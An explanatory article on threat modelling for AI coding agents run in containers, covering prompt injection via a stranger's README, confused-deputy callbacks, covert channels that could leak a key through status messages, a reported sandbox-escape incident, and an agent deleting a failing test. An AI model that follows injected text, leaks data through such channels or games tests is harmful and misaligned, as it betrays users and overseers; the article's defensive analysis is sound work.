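# Threat modelling for AI coding agents that run in containers and call back into an orchestrator

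## How a containerised coding agent works and what a threat model must answer

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read source code, run commands, edit files and test the result, often for many steps without a person intervening. Some agents run on a developer's own computer, but many services run them on servers and start a separate container (an isolated environment for running programs) for each task. A central program, the orchestrator, accepts the tasks, starts the containers and collects the results. This is now ordinary commercial practice. Anthropic, for example, made its hosted service generally available in September 2026, according to an update to its *Claude Code on the web*.

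A threat model of such a system is a structured account of what could go wrong, by malice or by accident, and what its builders do about it. Threat modelling is harder than usual for coding agents because the program inside the container runs commands that nobody wrote in advance, and text from strangers can influence those commands.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose Mira, a developer at a small firm, keeps an invoicing program in a repository (a store of source code and its history) on a code-hosting site. An automated test of the program's tax rounding has started to fail. She opens a coding-agent service's web page, picks the repository and types a request to fix the test.

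1. The orchestrator writes the task to its database: a task number, Mira's account, the name of the repository.
2. It starts a container on one of the service's machines, puts a clone (a full copy) of the repository inside and launches the agent program.
3. The agent program sends Mira's request to a language model, which runs elsewhere, and carries out the commands in the model's replies. It runs the tests, opens files and changes a line.
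4. Along the way it sends requests out of the container to the orchestrator, with its status and its logs. Each such request is a callback.
5. The last callback carries the patch, a list of the changed lines. The orchestrator turns it into a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the real repository, and Mira or a colleague reviews it.

Deployed services differ in the details. In Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, the orchestrator is called the control plane, and it places the task in a queue. A worker program on the customer's own machines claims the task, clones the repository and starts the agent, which streams events back over an encrypted web connection. The worker also keeps polling the control plane. If the polls stop, the worker's claim lapses after about 60 seconds, and the control plane later gives the task to another worker. The orchestrator therefore acts on the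 traffic it receives, as well as using it to keep the user informed. The hosted version, described in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Code in the cloud*, runs the agent in a virtual machine instead of a container like the one in Mira's service. The agent pushes a branch (a parallel line of changes) to the code host, and the user can create a pull request from it.

### The agent loop

The model only takes in and produces text. The agent program does the rest, including all access to the repository. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends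 the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

In Mira's task, the model's first reply contains a request to run the tests, and the output shows one total off by a cent. The next reply contains a request to read two files, and a later one contains an edit and a request to rerun the tests. The tests pass, and the final reply is a sentence for Mira. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes almost the same session, with three failing tests and four replies from the model. Developers who build on the software it describes can cap the number of tool-using rounds or the money spent, but neither is limited by default.

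Tool results have to go back into the prompt because the model cannot receive them any other way. Bolin explains that Codex does not rely on the server to remember a conversation between calls, so each request contains the whole history and the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same practice for the company's command-line agent. When the history approaches the limit on how much text the model can process at once (its context window), Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute.

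A file that the agent opened at the second step can therefore still be in the prompt at the twentieth, alongside Mira's request. Codex labels each message in the prompt with a role that ranks how much weight its content should have, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. The ranking changes how likely the model is to produce a given output, but text from a file can still affect that output.

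### What a container separates and what it shares

On Linux, a container is a group of ordinary processes. The kernel, the core of the operating system, restricts their view of the machine. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, each container has its own view of the filesystem, running processes and network. For example, a command that lists running programs in Mira's container shows only those of her task.

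All containers on a host share the host's kernel. When a program in a container asks to open a file, that kernel handles the request, so a flaw in the kernel could let code out of the container. Operators who cannot accept that risk choose stronger isolation, such as a virtual machine with its own kernel.

The strength of a container also depends on how the operator starts it. The hardened configuration in Anthropic's guide removes special system privileges, caps memory and the number of processes, and disconnects the network. But a coding agent still needs to reach the model and the orchestrator. The guide therefore gives the container a single local connection to a proxy, a relay program on the host that forwards permitted requests, and warns that the agent can send data to any destination the proxy allows. A callback is the same kind of exit, opened on purpose by the designers, so even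 a perfect kernel would not make it safe.

The term agent runtime covers everything in the container: the agent program, the commands it issues and the code it writes or installs, all steered by the model's outputs. It includes more than the agent program because that program has limited oversight of what it runs. The program can inspect a command beforehand, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once a command starts a further process, the program neither sees nor controls what that process does. Mira's test suite is such a process, and it executes whatever code the repository and its dependencies contain.

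### Principals, boundaries and deputies

A principal is a person or program to which a system attributes requests and grants permissions. Mira is one, and the agent runtime for her task can be another if the service gives it its own identity. If the runtime's callbacks arrived under Mira's login, the orchestrator could not tell her requests from the agent's. Anthropic avoids one version of this problem in its self-hosted environments by issuing each session its own token for calls to the model.

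Each principal's trust level defines what it may instruct, read and change, and what the design assumes it will not do. For example, Mira may start tasks on her repository and read their logs, and the design assumes that she will not give her password to a stranger. A principal is "untrusted" if the system's security does not depend on it, so an agent runtime can be untrusted even if it behaves perfectly in every task.

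A trust boundary is a line across which data or requests pass between components of different trust levels. In the example, one such boundary lies between the container and the orchestrator, and every callback crosses it. Leath and Huang (2026) argue in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that agents complicate this approach, because the model's output determines at run time which boundaries a request will cross. They wrote the article to present their own scanning tool, but their objection holds for the kind of agent they scanned, whose shell, database and web tools all ran with the full privileges of the application. The objection is weaker when each task runs in its own container. The model's output still determines what the agent runtime attempts, but the operator fixes the exits from the container, so they can be listed.

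Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction although the text's author has no authority to instruct it. Suppose a stranger with no account on the service has added a paragraph to the README of a library that Mira's program uses, telling AI agents to do an unrelated task that Mira never asked for. When the agent opens the file to learn about rounding, the loop appends the paragraph to the prompt, and the model's next reply may follow it.

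Prompt injection works because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, in which a database executes data from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database does have separate channels for commands and data. Training a model to favour instructions from the right source, or marking the untrusted parts of the prompt, only makes prompt injection less likely to succeed. David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever eliminate the problem. That prediction could be wrong, but a designer who plans around it loses little if it is.

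David C proposes viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost.

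A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its own authority for a party who lacks that authority. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which permissions applied to a particular write. The obvious repairs fail because a check for the billing file's name leaves every other sensitive file exposed, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with legitimate business there. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission for a different purpose.

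Mira's orchestrator could have the same flaw. It has permission to open pull requests on every customer's repository. Suppose the last callback contains both the patch and the name of the repository to change, and the orchestrator uses that name without checking it. An agent runtime with no rights over another firm's code could then use the orchestrator's rights to open a pull request there. This breaks the assumption that an agent runtime will only name its own repository. The fix is for the orchestrator to look up the name in its own record of the task.

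An orchestrator can be repaired this way because it is conventional software with rules that people can inspect. David C argues that no equivalent repair exists for the model. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. For a containerised agent, this suggests a goal that security researchers call containment, which means that effects outside the container stay within what the task was entitled to do, whatever happens inside.

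### Four questions and six kinds of threat

Threat modelling predates coding agents, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces it to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, how to respond, and whether the team did "a good enough job". Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, uses "a good job" in the last question. The Manifesto's wording seems more useful here because the team must say how much risk it will accept.

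Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) answers the first question by having the team identify processes, data stores, data flows and external entities. In Mira's case, the processes are the orchestrator and the agent runtime, and the data stores are the orchestrator's database and the clone. The data flows include the callback and the call to the model. The external entities are Mira, the model provider and the code host. The team answers the second question by going through that list with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat named after their initials.

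| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Posing as someone or something else |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone with no right to see it |
| Denial of service | Availability | Using up or disabling what others need |
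| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities that nobody granted |

Microsoft's *The Threats To Our Products*, the memo that introduced the list, referred to spoofing "user identity". Microsoft later widened the definition to include things as well as people, which fits here because one task's container might pose as another's. On repudiation, Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a table drawn from a book by Shostack, notes that a denial can be honest or false and that the designer should ask what evidence exists. If the service's only record of Mira's task is the log that arrived by callback, the only evidence about the agent runtime came from the runtime itself.

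Prompt injection may lead to any of STRIDE's six categories of threat, depending on what the agent runtime can reach, but it is not itself one of them. Leath and Huang similarly object that STRIDE is applied to one component or boundary at a time, while attacks on agents pass through several. A team can compensate by tracing each piece of outside text from where it enters the prompt to the last place it could have an effect.

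The third question calls for a decision on every threat: remove it, limit the damage, or accept it knowingly. For the fourth, the team needs a claim that a test could refute, such as "No callback from this container can alter another user's task." This is better than "The agent resists manipulation," which one clever paragraph can refute at any time.

### What there is to protect

An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would harm the people who rely on the system. Mira's task touches eight.

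- The host, meaning the machine whose kernel runs her container and perhaps several others. In its guide for operators of self-hosted workers, Anthropic describes what runs there as "arbitrary, model-directed code".
- The orchestrator's database, which holds the facts that later decisions depend on: whose task this is, which repository it concerns, whether it has finished.
- Other users' tasks, with their requests, code and results.
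- Credentials, such as the key for the model and the token for the code host. Some open far more than one task. The shared secret with which Anthropic's self-hosted workers register can claim any session in the queue, and where that secret sits on the worker machines, the guide tells operators to assume that every session can read it.
- The source code in the clone, which may be confidential and may have passwords lying in it. Even a read-only copy can expose those. Part of the code also leaves the container in normal operation, because tool outputs go to wherever the model runs, as Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* makes plain for containers on a customer's own machines.
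- The real repository. Here the worry is alteration more than exposure, since colleagues, build servers and eventually customers run what it contains.
- The audit record, the evidence of who did what. It is worth little if the agent runtime can edit it.
- The compute budget: machine time and charges for the model. A loop with no cap can spend it without any attacker being involved.

These assets depend on one another. A leaked code-host token puts the real repository at risk, and a falsified database row can send a correct patch to the wrong place.

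### The same agent on a developer's own machine

If Mira had run the agent on her laptop, it would have worked with her own permissions, which NVIDIA's security team describes as the default for command-line agents. Developers' machines commonly hold cloud passwords, access tokens and login keys for other computers, and the agent's processes often inherit them even when the task doesn't need them. A container on a server can start with almost none of these credentials. Anthropic's hosted sessions, for example, receive only the repository, not the user's local configuration. Anthropic keeps the user's credentials for the code host on its own servers, where a proxy attaches them to requests.

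On the laptop, Mira can approve each command before it runs. NVIDIA doubts how much this helps, because people who see many such requests get into the habit of agreeing. Anthropic's hosted service has no mode in which the user confirms every action. The user can ask to approve a plan before editing starts, let the agent edit and push without stopping, or have an automated classifier review the agent's actions. With less user supervision, security depends more on what the container and the orchestrator permit.

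Moving the agent to a server also changes who can be harmed. A mishap on the laptop mainly harms Mira and whatever her accounts can reach. A service has an orchestrator with authority over many repositories, a callback into that orchestrator, and machines that run work for strangers. In Anthropic's self-hosted environments, any member of the customer's organisation can send a task to any of that organisation's environments. Anthropic advises operators to assume that all of these members can execute code on each worker machine, and to keep nothing on it that any of them should not read.

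## Why security theory treats the agent as untrusted

By the early 1970s, computer scientists were asking how to run a program they had no reason to trust. Most of the arguments for distrusting a coding agent come from their answers, which recent work applies to language models.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The operating system already blocks the program from every file the customer has not given it, but the program can still do the job badly or leak the data to the program's owner. Lampson observed that bad work shows up in the output, while a leak generally leaves no sign. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would work for any program, even if it stopped some useful programs from working.

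The strictest solution is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical because even opening a file requires a call to the operating system. He therefore allowed calls under a rule he named transitivity, which requires the system to confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. Trusting a program here means believing that it will neither leak the data nor help a confined program leak it.

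Even then, a confined program can leak data by writing it to storage that an outsider later reads. It can also use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, whose amount could encode data. Lampson estimated that a fixed form of bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program can also use covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. For example, it can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program observes the changes in speed.

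Like the bill in Lampson's example, a callback can leak information, but it can carry far more. Lampson's rule was that the customer, not the program, should determine what goes into such channels. An orchestrator can nearly follow this rule for a status report by accepting only a few fixed words. It cannot do this for a patch, because Mira wants the agent to write the patch's content.

Lampson dealt only with secrecy, but a coding agent can also change things. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), also covered unauthorised modification and denial of use, and noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. They explained that security is hard to demonstrate because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so a proof must show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use reveals little about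 whether a system is secure, since ordinary users do not look for improper ways in. Because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### The model outside the trusted computing base

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, applies these ideas to AI agents. It separates the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for the security claims to hold, from everything else. These components are the host's operating system, the isolation software, the security policy and the reference monitor, which checks each request against the policy and can't be bypassed. Security engineers usually trace the idea of a reference monitor to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972),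 a report for the US Air Force.

The position paper places the model outside the trusted computing base. It makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour or its resistance to manipulation, and allows that the model may be misaligned or have a backdoor. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can widen it.

The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted computing base. An operating-system kernel must safely handle any request from a hostile program, and every interface the agent can reach must meet the same standard. In Mira's service, the code that receives callbacks must safely handle malformed, repeated, oversized and out-of-order messages. A developer who assumes that callbacks always come from the company's own agent program will probably not write code to handle them.

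For Mira's service, the trusted computing base includes the host's kernel, the container software, the proxy and the parts of the orchestrator that identify tasks and check their requests. It excludes the agent program, even if the same company wrote it, because injected text can steer the agent and other code in the container may be able to alter it. A safety check inside the agent program may prevent many accidents, but the security guarantee cannot depend on that check.

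The position paper argues against relying on a second model as the reference monitor. Nobody can state precisely which requests such a model would refuse, so there is no specification to verify it against, and an attacker can craft inputs for the second model too. The paper does accept models as an extra layer of defence. It also conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that depend on a model separating instructions from data. The design argument requires only the weaker claim that nobody can yet verify that a model will refuse every prohibited action.

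### One adversary for three causes

An agent can cause harm because its user misuses it, because the model errs or has aims of its own, or because an outsider manipulates it. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) treats these causes together in a design for agents that administer clusters of containers. His list of adversary capabilities includes injected content, a malicious tool server, an insider with few privileges and "benign failure", in which no adversary is present. He assumes that a successful injection gives the adversary full control over what the agent does next: "we grant the attacker the agent". He reports no measurements, so the case for this assumption rests on reasoning, which is set out below for Mira's task.

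1. Mira might ask the agent to fetch another firm's code. The model might misread the failing test and try to delete a branch, or try to delete it for some purpose of its own. A stranger's paragraph in a README might tell it to do the same.
2. To do harm outside the container, each of these causes needs a request to leave the container. The orchestrator receives a request to delete a branch, and nothing in the request reliably shows which cause lay behind it.
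3. Let B be the set of everything the agent runtime could do, for all possible code and all possible model outputs. Misuse, error, misalignment and outside attack each produce some members of B. An adversary who controls everything in the container can produce any of them.
4. If the checks outside the container hold for every member of B, they hold for each of these causes and for any combination of them.

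This is the single-adversary assumption. Saltzer and Schroeder had already reasoned similarly when they justified least privilege mainly as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error".

This reasoning covers only harm that passes through the container. Mira can also log in to the website and merge a pull request herself, and a stranger may have an account on the same service. The threat model has to treat them as separate principals with their own permissions. It also has to account for an outside partner who watches for signals from the container, as the program's owner does in Lampson's problem.

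The main benefit of treating the agent as untrusted is a security guarantee that does not depend on the model. The operator can replace the model without redoing the security argument, and engineers can test the orchestrator without a model by sending it arbitrary requests. Improvements also accumulate because, as the position paper points out, narrowing the permitted actions preserves every earlier exclusion, provided that enforcement is correct and the policy's meaning stays the same.

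Assuming that the agent is untrusted does not show how likely each cause of harmful behaviour is. The analysis would be the same if honest mistakes happened every day and attacks once a year, so an operator with a limited budget needs other evidence to decide what to fix first. The right response also depends on the cause. An operator may close the account of a user who misbehaves, but should not close an account because its user's agent followed a stranger's instructions.

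### The containment property

*Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, explains that isolation is not enough because it limits where an agent's effects can reach, but not what the agent does with the access it has. *Kairos* uses "confinement" to mean isolation combined with a monitor at the boundary, so that effects can leave only through the monitor, after it releases them. For a service that runs many tasks, the goal must also include which effects each task may have.

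Let T be a task and G(T) its set of grants. Each grant permits T to perform one operation on one object through one interface. An effect on an outside asset is a change to it, a disclosure of it, or a delivery of data from the container to a recipient outside. The containment property, adapted here to coding agents from the older idea of confinement, is:

> If any code or model output inside task T's container affects an outside asset, some grant in G(T) permits that effect.

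With B as above and E(b) for the outside effects of a behaviour b, this becomes:

> for all b in B and all e in E(b), there is a g in G(T) such that g permits e.

The property applies to the effects of the container's behaviour, even when another component carries them out. For example, a container might send a harmless-looking request that causes the orchestrator to overwrite another customer's record. A rule that covered only the container's requests would miss that overwrite.

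### Working through three grants

Suppose the operator intends Mira's task to have the three grants below. A real list would also include the call to the model.

| Operation | Object | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Set the status | The record of Mira's task | Status callback |
| Open one pull request | Mira's invoicing repository | Result callback |
| Download packages | One public package registry | Package proxy |

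The table lists what the operator intends to allow. To find G(T), the operator must also determine what each service behind these interfaces can do with its own authority.

The orchestrator handles the status callback and can write to every record in its database. If it reads the task number from the message, the container can change the status of anyone's task, and G(T) contains an entry for every record. If it derives the number from a token that it issued to this container alone, G(T) contains an entry for only one record. The orchestrator also acts on the status, so if "finished" causes it to shut down the container, charge Mira's account and notify her, those effects belong in G(T) too.

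Suppose the orchestrator looks up the repository in its own records, so the container cannot name another firm's. Opening the pull request may still cause the firm's build server to test the proposed code. The agent can change the tests and build scripts, so the server may run code chosen by the agent with the server's credentials. If those credentials allow publishing a release, G(T) includes publishing a release of the invoicing program, even though the orchestrator worked correctly. The firm can remove this ability from G(T) by building unreviewed patches without credentials.

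The package proxy needs internet access to fetch packages. If it fetches whatever address a request contains, G(T) includes contacting any address. According to the position paper, this kind of failure occurred in an incident at OpenAI, where a package service made outside requests on behalf of agents that had no direct access. The service also had shared storage through which supposedly separate runs could communicate. The fix is a proxy that contacts only the intended registry and has no storage that containers can write to.

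The same procedure works for any grant. For each service the container can reach, the operator lists every effect that the task's requests can make the service produce, then repeats this for the services it calls until nothing new appears. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar regress for file permissions. To find out whether a user could access a file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he may change the list of who has access, whether he may change who may change that list, and so on. They also saw no conceptual reason to distinguish direct access to data from access through another program.

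The property is false if an operator leaves these entries off the list. Including them all makes it true, but it may still be worthless, because any system satisfies it if the list is long enough. Its value depends on whether Mira's firm would accept every entry on the complete list.

Hardy offers one way to keep the list short. His company first let its compiler declare whose authority it was using for each operation, but some programs soon needed more than two such "hats". He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and authorise its use. In Mira's service, the code that opens pull requests would receive a token for her repository and no general permission, so a callback would not supply a separate repository name that could be wrong. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later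 gave what they call the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns the influence of untrusted data on trusted operations.

### The conditions for containment

The position paper's principles of complete mediation, tamper resistance, least privilege and secure information flow each support a different part of the property.

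Complete mediation means that the reference monitor checks every request. Without it, the word "every" in the property is unjustified. Saltzer and Schroeder say it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which here means tying each callback to its task. They were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, which could let a token keep working after Mira has cancelled her task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take. The monitor must therefore also compare the operation and the object with G(T).

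The position paper allows a reference monitor to consist of separate enforcement points, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action. In Mira's service, the orchestrator would check callbacks, the proxy would check network requests, and the kernel would keep the container from bypassing them.

Tamper resistance means the agent runtime cannot change the monitor, the policy or the record of its grants. A small monitor is easier to protect and inspect, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism. A large orchestrator that parses logs, renders web pages and checks permissions in one program therefore makes a poor monitor. A small gateway in front of it could check permissions instead, but the orchestrator must still handle whatever the gateway lets through.

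Least privilege keeps G(T) short. The property can hold without least privilege, but it then guarantees very little. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults helps because designers who follow it list what is permitted and refuse the rest. If the operator forgets to permit something, a task fails and someone notices, whereas everything appears to work if the operator forgets to prohibit something.

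Secure information flow concerns what permitted messages contain. A status message can go to the right record and still carry a password from the clone. A grant to send data must therefore specify which data may go to which recipients. The monitor must also control the orchestrator's replies, because they can bring secrets into the container.

If enforcement is correct, a short induction proves that the system always satisfies its safety rules. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) gives a version in which a logic solver checks each action. The system starts in a state that satisfies the rules. Suppose it still does after k steps. The monitor allows the model's next action only if the resulting state satisfies the rules, so the system also satisfies them after k + 1 steps. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chose the action, so it covers a hostile model as well as a careless one.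 It does depend on complete mediation, and on the rules expressing what their writers intended.

Complete mediation may be the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) counts least privilege among the staples of security practice but finds that simplicity and complete mediation "failed to thrive". The position paper also counts people as a source of failure, since a user may approve a request without understanding it and an administrator may write a policy that is too permissive.

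### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A rule of thumb offers a quicker check than a full list of grants. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises people who combine tools to avoid giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the data and send it out.

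Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for a single session. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs (A);
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it changes state or communicates externally (C).

If a task needs all three in a single session, the agent should not work autonomously and must be supervised by a person or through another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes state changes that send no data to anyone, such as deleting a branch.

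Mira's task has all three, since the agent reads a stranger's README, holds her firm's private code and produces a pull request. Mira reviews the patch, which provides some of the supervision Meta asks for, but by then the agent has sent status messages, logs and package requests that nobody reviewed. How much an exit matters also depends on who can see what leaves through it. Mira's colleagues can see a pull request in a private repository, but anyone can see one in a public repository.

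Meta's own example of a coding agent keeps B and C and gives up A by filtering the agent's inputs according to who wrote them. For Mira, that could rule out the documentation for the library she needs. Another option is to divide the task into stages, so that the stage exposed to untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content. Wang and Zheng (2026) propose this in *Sandlock*, arguing that a single sandbox cannot separate the parts of the trifecta when a legitimate step needs all of them.

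External communication is usually the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026). He praises OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT because it limits outbound requests with fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. OpenAI's head of security acknowledged that the mode reduces functionality and said it was not meant for everyone. A coding-agent service cannot remove external communication entirely because it has to send out the patch. It can only restrict the outbound channels and control who receives what is sent through them.

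Both rules are coarser than the containment property. Meta says its rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. A service could satisfy the Rule of Two and still let one task change another task's record.

### Objections to the argument

The policy may not express what the user meant. Mira asked the agent to fix a failing test, and a patch that deletes the test would make the failure disappear. The agent's permission to open a pull request allows that patch just as it allows a good one. The position paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures the user's intention. The containment property therefore does not assure the quality of the work. Lampson could expect bad output to be visible, but reviewers may miss a subtle flaw in a patch.

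Actions that are each permitted can also do harm in combination. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares a language-model agent with a reference agent that runs behind the same monitor and starts in the same state. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to an agent that has to pay a bill. The reference agent follows a plan that a planner fixed before anyone read untrusted content, and it pays at most once. The agent that obeys an injected instruction pays the attacker and then the bill. The monitor allows both payments, so checking each action separately misses the problem, but the comparison reveals the extra payment. A grant can limit the number of actions, as "open one pull request" does, but a limit of one payment would not ensure that the right party received it.

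Covert channels also remain. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and suggested limiting their capacity as an easier alternative to closing them. Even a tightly restricted legitimate channel can carry a secret. If a container must send exactly one of four status words each minute, each word can carry two bits, so a 128-bit key could leave in 64 minutes if the intended recipient can see the statuses. The timing of messages and the load on a shared host could carry more. Wang and Zheng exclude side channels and kernel flaws from their threat model. An operator who does the same should state the exclusion as part of the containment property, which would otherwise be overstated.

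A narrow policy also makes the agent less useful. Wang and Zheng observe that the right permissions often depend on information that appears only while the task runs. For example, installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow should run without it. A fixed list of permissions must either allow network access throughout or block the installation. Changing permissions during the task solves this, but the component that decides when to change them then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

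The objection most relevant to future systems is that a capable enough agent will find flaws in the components that confine it. The position paper argues that the OpenAI incident involved breaches of known principles, and so does not show that containment is inherently ineffective. That seems right, but it is a limited answer, because the proof assumes a correct trusted computing base, and this assumption is harder to satisfy when the agent is better at finding flaws. The paper acknowledges that such systems are difficult to build and validate, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

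### What the position paper leaves unsolved

One of the three research problems the paper identifies is separating instructions from data inside the model. This separation still has no agreed formal definition, and an agent that ignored every instruction in its data would be much less useful, because it often has to learn from documentation how to proceed. Some attacks would also remain possible, since false data can lead an agent to use a tool with the wrong arguments even if it follows no instructions in the data. The containment property does not depend on solving this problem, because it assumes that the separation fails.

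Another problem is turning a request in ordinary language into a policy that a monitor can enforce. Ideally, the two would agree on whether to allow each action in every state the system can reach. No procedure can check this with certainty, because ordinary language is ambiguous. The authors would like researchers to define terms such as "sensitive" for a particular system, find restricted forms of language that make checking more reliable, and bound how far a generated policy can depart from the request. A coding-agent service can avoid part of the difficulty. Mira picks her repository from a list, so the orchestrator can write the grant for that repository without interpreting her prose, though it still has to interpret "fix the test".

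The last problem is tracking information through the model. A monitor can label data by source and restrict where each label may go, but nobody knows how to determine which inputs influenced a particular output of a language model. For now, the only safe rule is to give the output the labels of all its inputs. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar system in the 1970s called ADEPT, which marked each new file with the highest classification of any data used to create it. With an agent, data soon accumulates so many labels that they no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

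Mira's agent reads her firm's private code and a stranger's README in the same prompt. Under the safe rule, output inherits the restrictions on every input, so everything the agent writes afterwards is both confidential and untrusted, including a correct one-line fix. It is also unclear how finely to label a prompt, because the model receives it as one stream of tokens. One suggested remedy is to measure how much each input affects the output, by removing or changing inputs or by studying the model's internal workings. Another is to allow controlled exceptions, in which an authorised person or rule releases selected secrets or accepts selected untrusted data for a defined purpose.

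## Whom published threat models trust

A design that does not trust the agent still has to trust the people who administer the host, write the policy and, usually, read the patch. Several projects and researchers have published threat models that record whom they trust. Comparing these models shows which assumptions builders share and where they disagree, but not whether the assumptions are true. For example, a design may depend on careful review when the reviewer is too tired to read the patch closely.

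The seven models compared here cover different kinds of system. Podala Narasimha's design is for agents that administer clusters. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes Terok, an open-source program that runs each coding task in its own container. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents ZTAC, a prototype for Apple computers in which the agent must ask a broker outside its sandbox for every file, command and network request. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes running the agent in a small virtual machine, also on Apple computers. Apache Magpie (2026) is a framework that lets maintainers of open-source projects use agents to handle security reports, code reviews and releases. Pangolin Scale's *Threat model* covers a system that sends each task to a throwaway container and keeps a record for auditors. hyperhive's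 *Security model* covers a group of agents that each have a container and their own accounts on a code host and a chat server.

Terok, ZTAC, SideKernel and Magpie mostly run on the user's own machine, so the operator and the user are often the same person. The two are separate in a hosted service like Mira's, so its builders can't copy the four systems' trust assumptions unchanged.

The maintainers of Apache Magpie label each claim in their threat model with its origin, such as written documentation or an inference from the code, and nobody may dismiss a vulnerability report based on an inference. They also tested a draft of the model against about 40 past issues and code changes. Three claims would have led them to dismiss problems that the project had fixed, so they narrowed those claims. One of the three had listed some development tools as unsupported, although the project had already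 fixed a flaw in one of them. This kind of check only catches mistakes that past reports expose.

### The operator

The operator writes the policy, holds the keys and starts the containers. He can usually read everything in the system and change any setting. Most of the seven models assume that he does not abuse this power. Commey lists the operator among the trusted components, and Apache Magpie excludes a malicious operator from its threat model. If the operator does abuse his power, most of the other controls fail, because he can switch them off.

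The operator can also switch off protections by accident. Apache Magpie gives the example of a maintainer who lets the agent read a folder of credentials while debugging a login problem and forgets to undo the change, so the next agent run can read them too. An automated check examines the settings that the project ships but doesn't cover local edits, and the maintainers accept this risk. They would reconsider if some mechanism could attest which settings were in force during a run. Pangolin Scale normally withholds the worker's cloud credentials from the agent, but a single wildcard in the operator's configuration passes all of them through. The documentation warns about this, but the software doesn't prevent it.

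Unlike the other models, Pangolin Scale considers that a malicious operator might tamper with the audit record. Each log entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous one, so deleting an entry leaves a detectable break. In the strongest configuration, a hash of the whole log is also kept in storage that even the account's owner cannot alter for a fixed period. An employee of Mira's service could not then change the record of which task had opened a pull request without detection. By default, however, that hash stays in local storage, where someone who controls the database could rewrite both the log and the hash. The scheme also cannot stop an operator who holds the signing key from signing a false record in the first place. That key is currently a temporary local one, and the project describes the resulting signatures as demo-grade.

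### The user

Mira can start and cancel tasks, read their logs and review the results, so the design also assumes that she reads what she approves. Her account needs limits even when the login is genuine.

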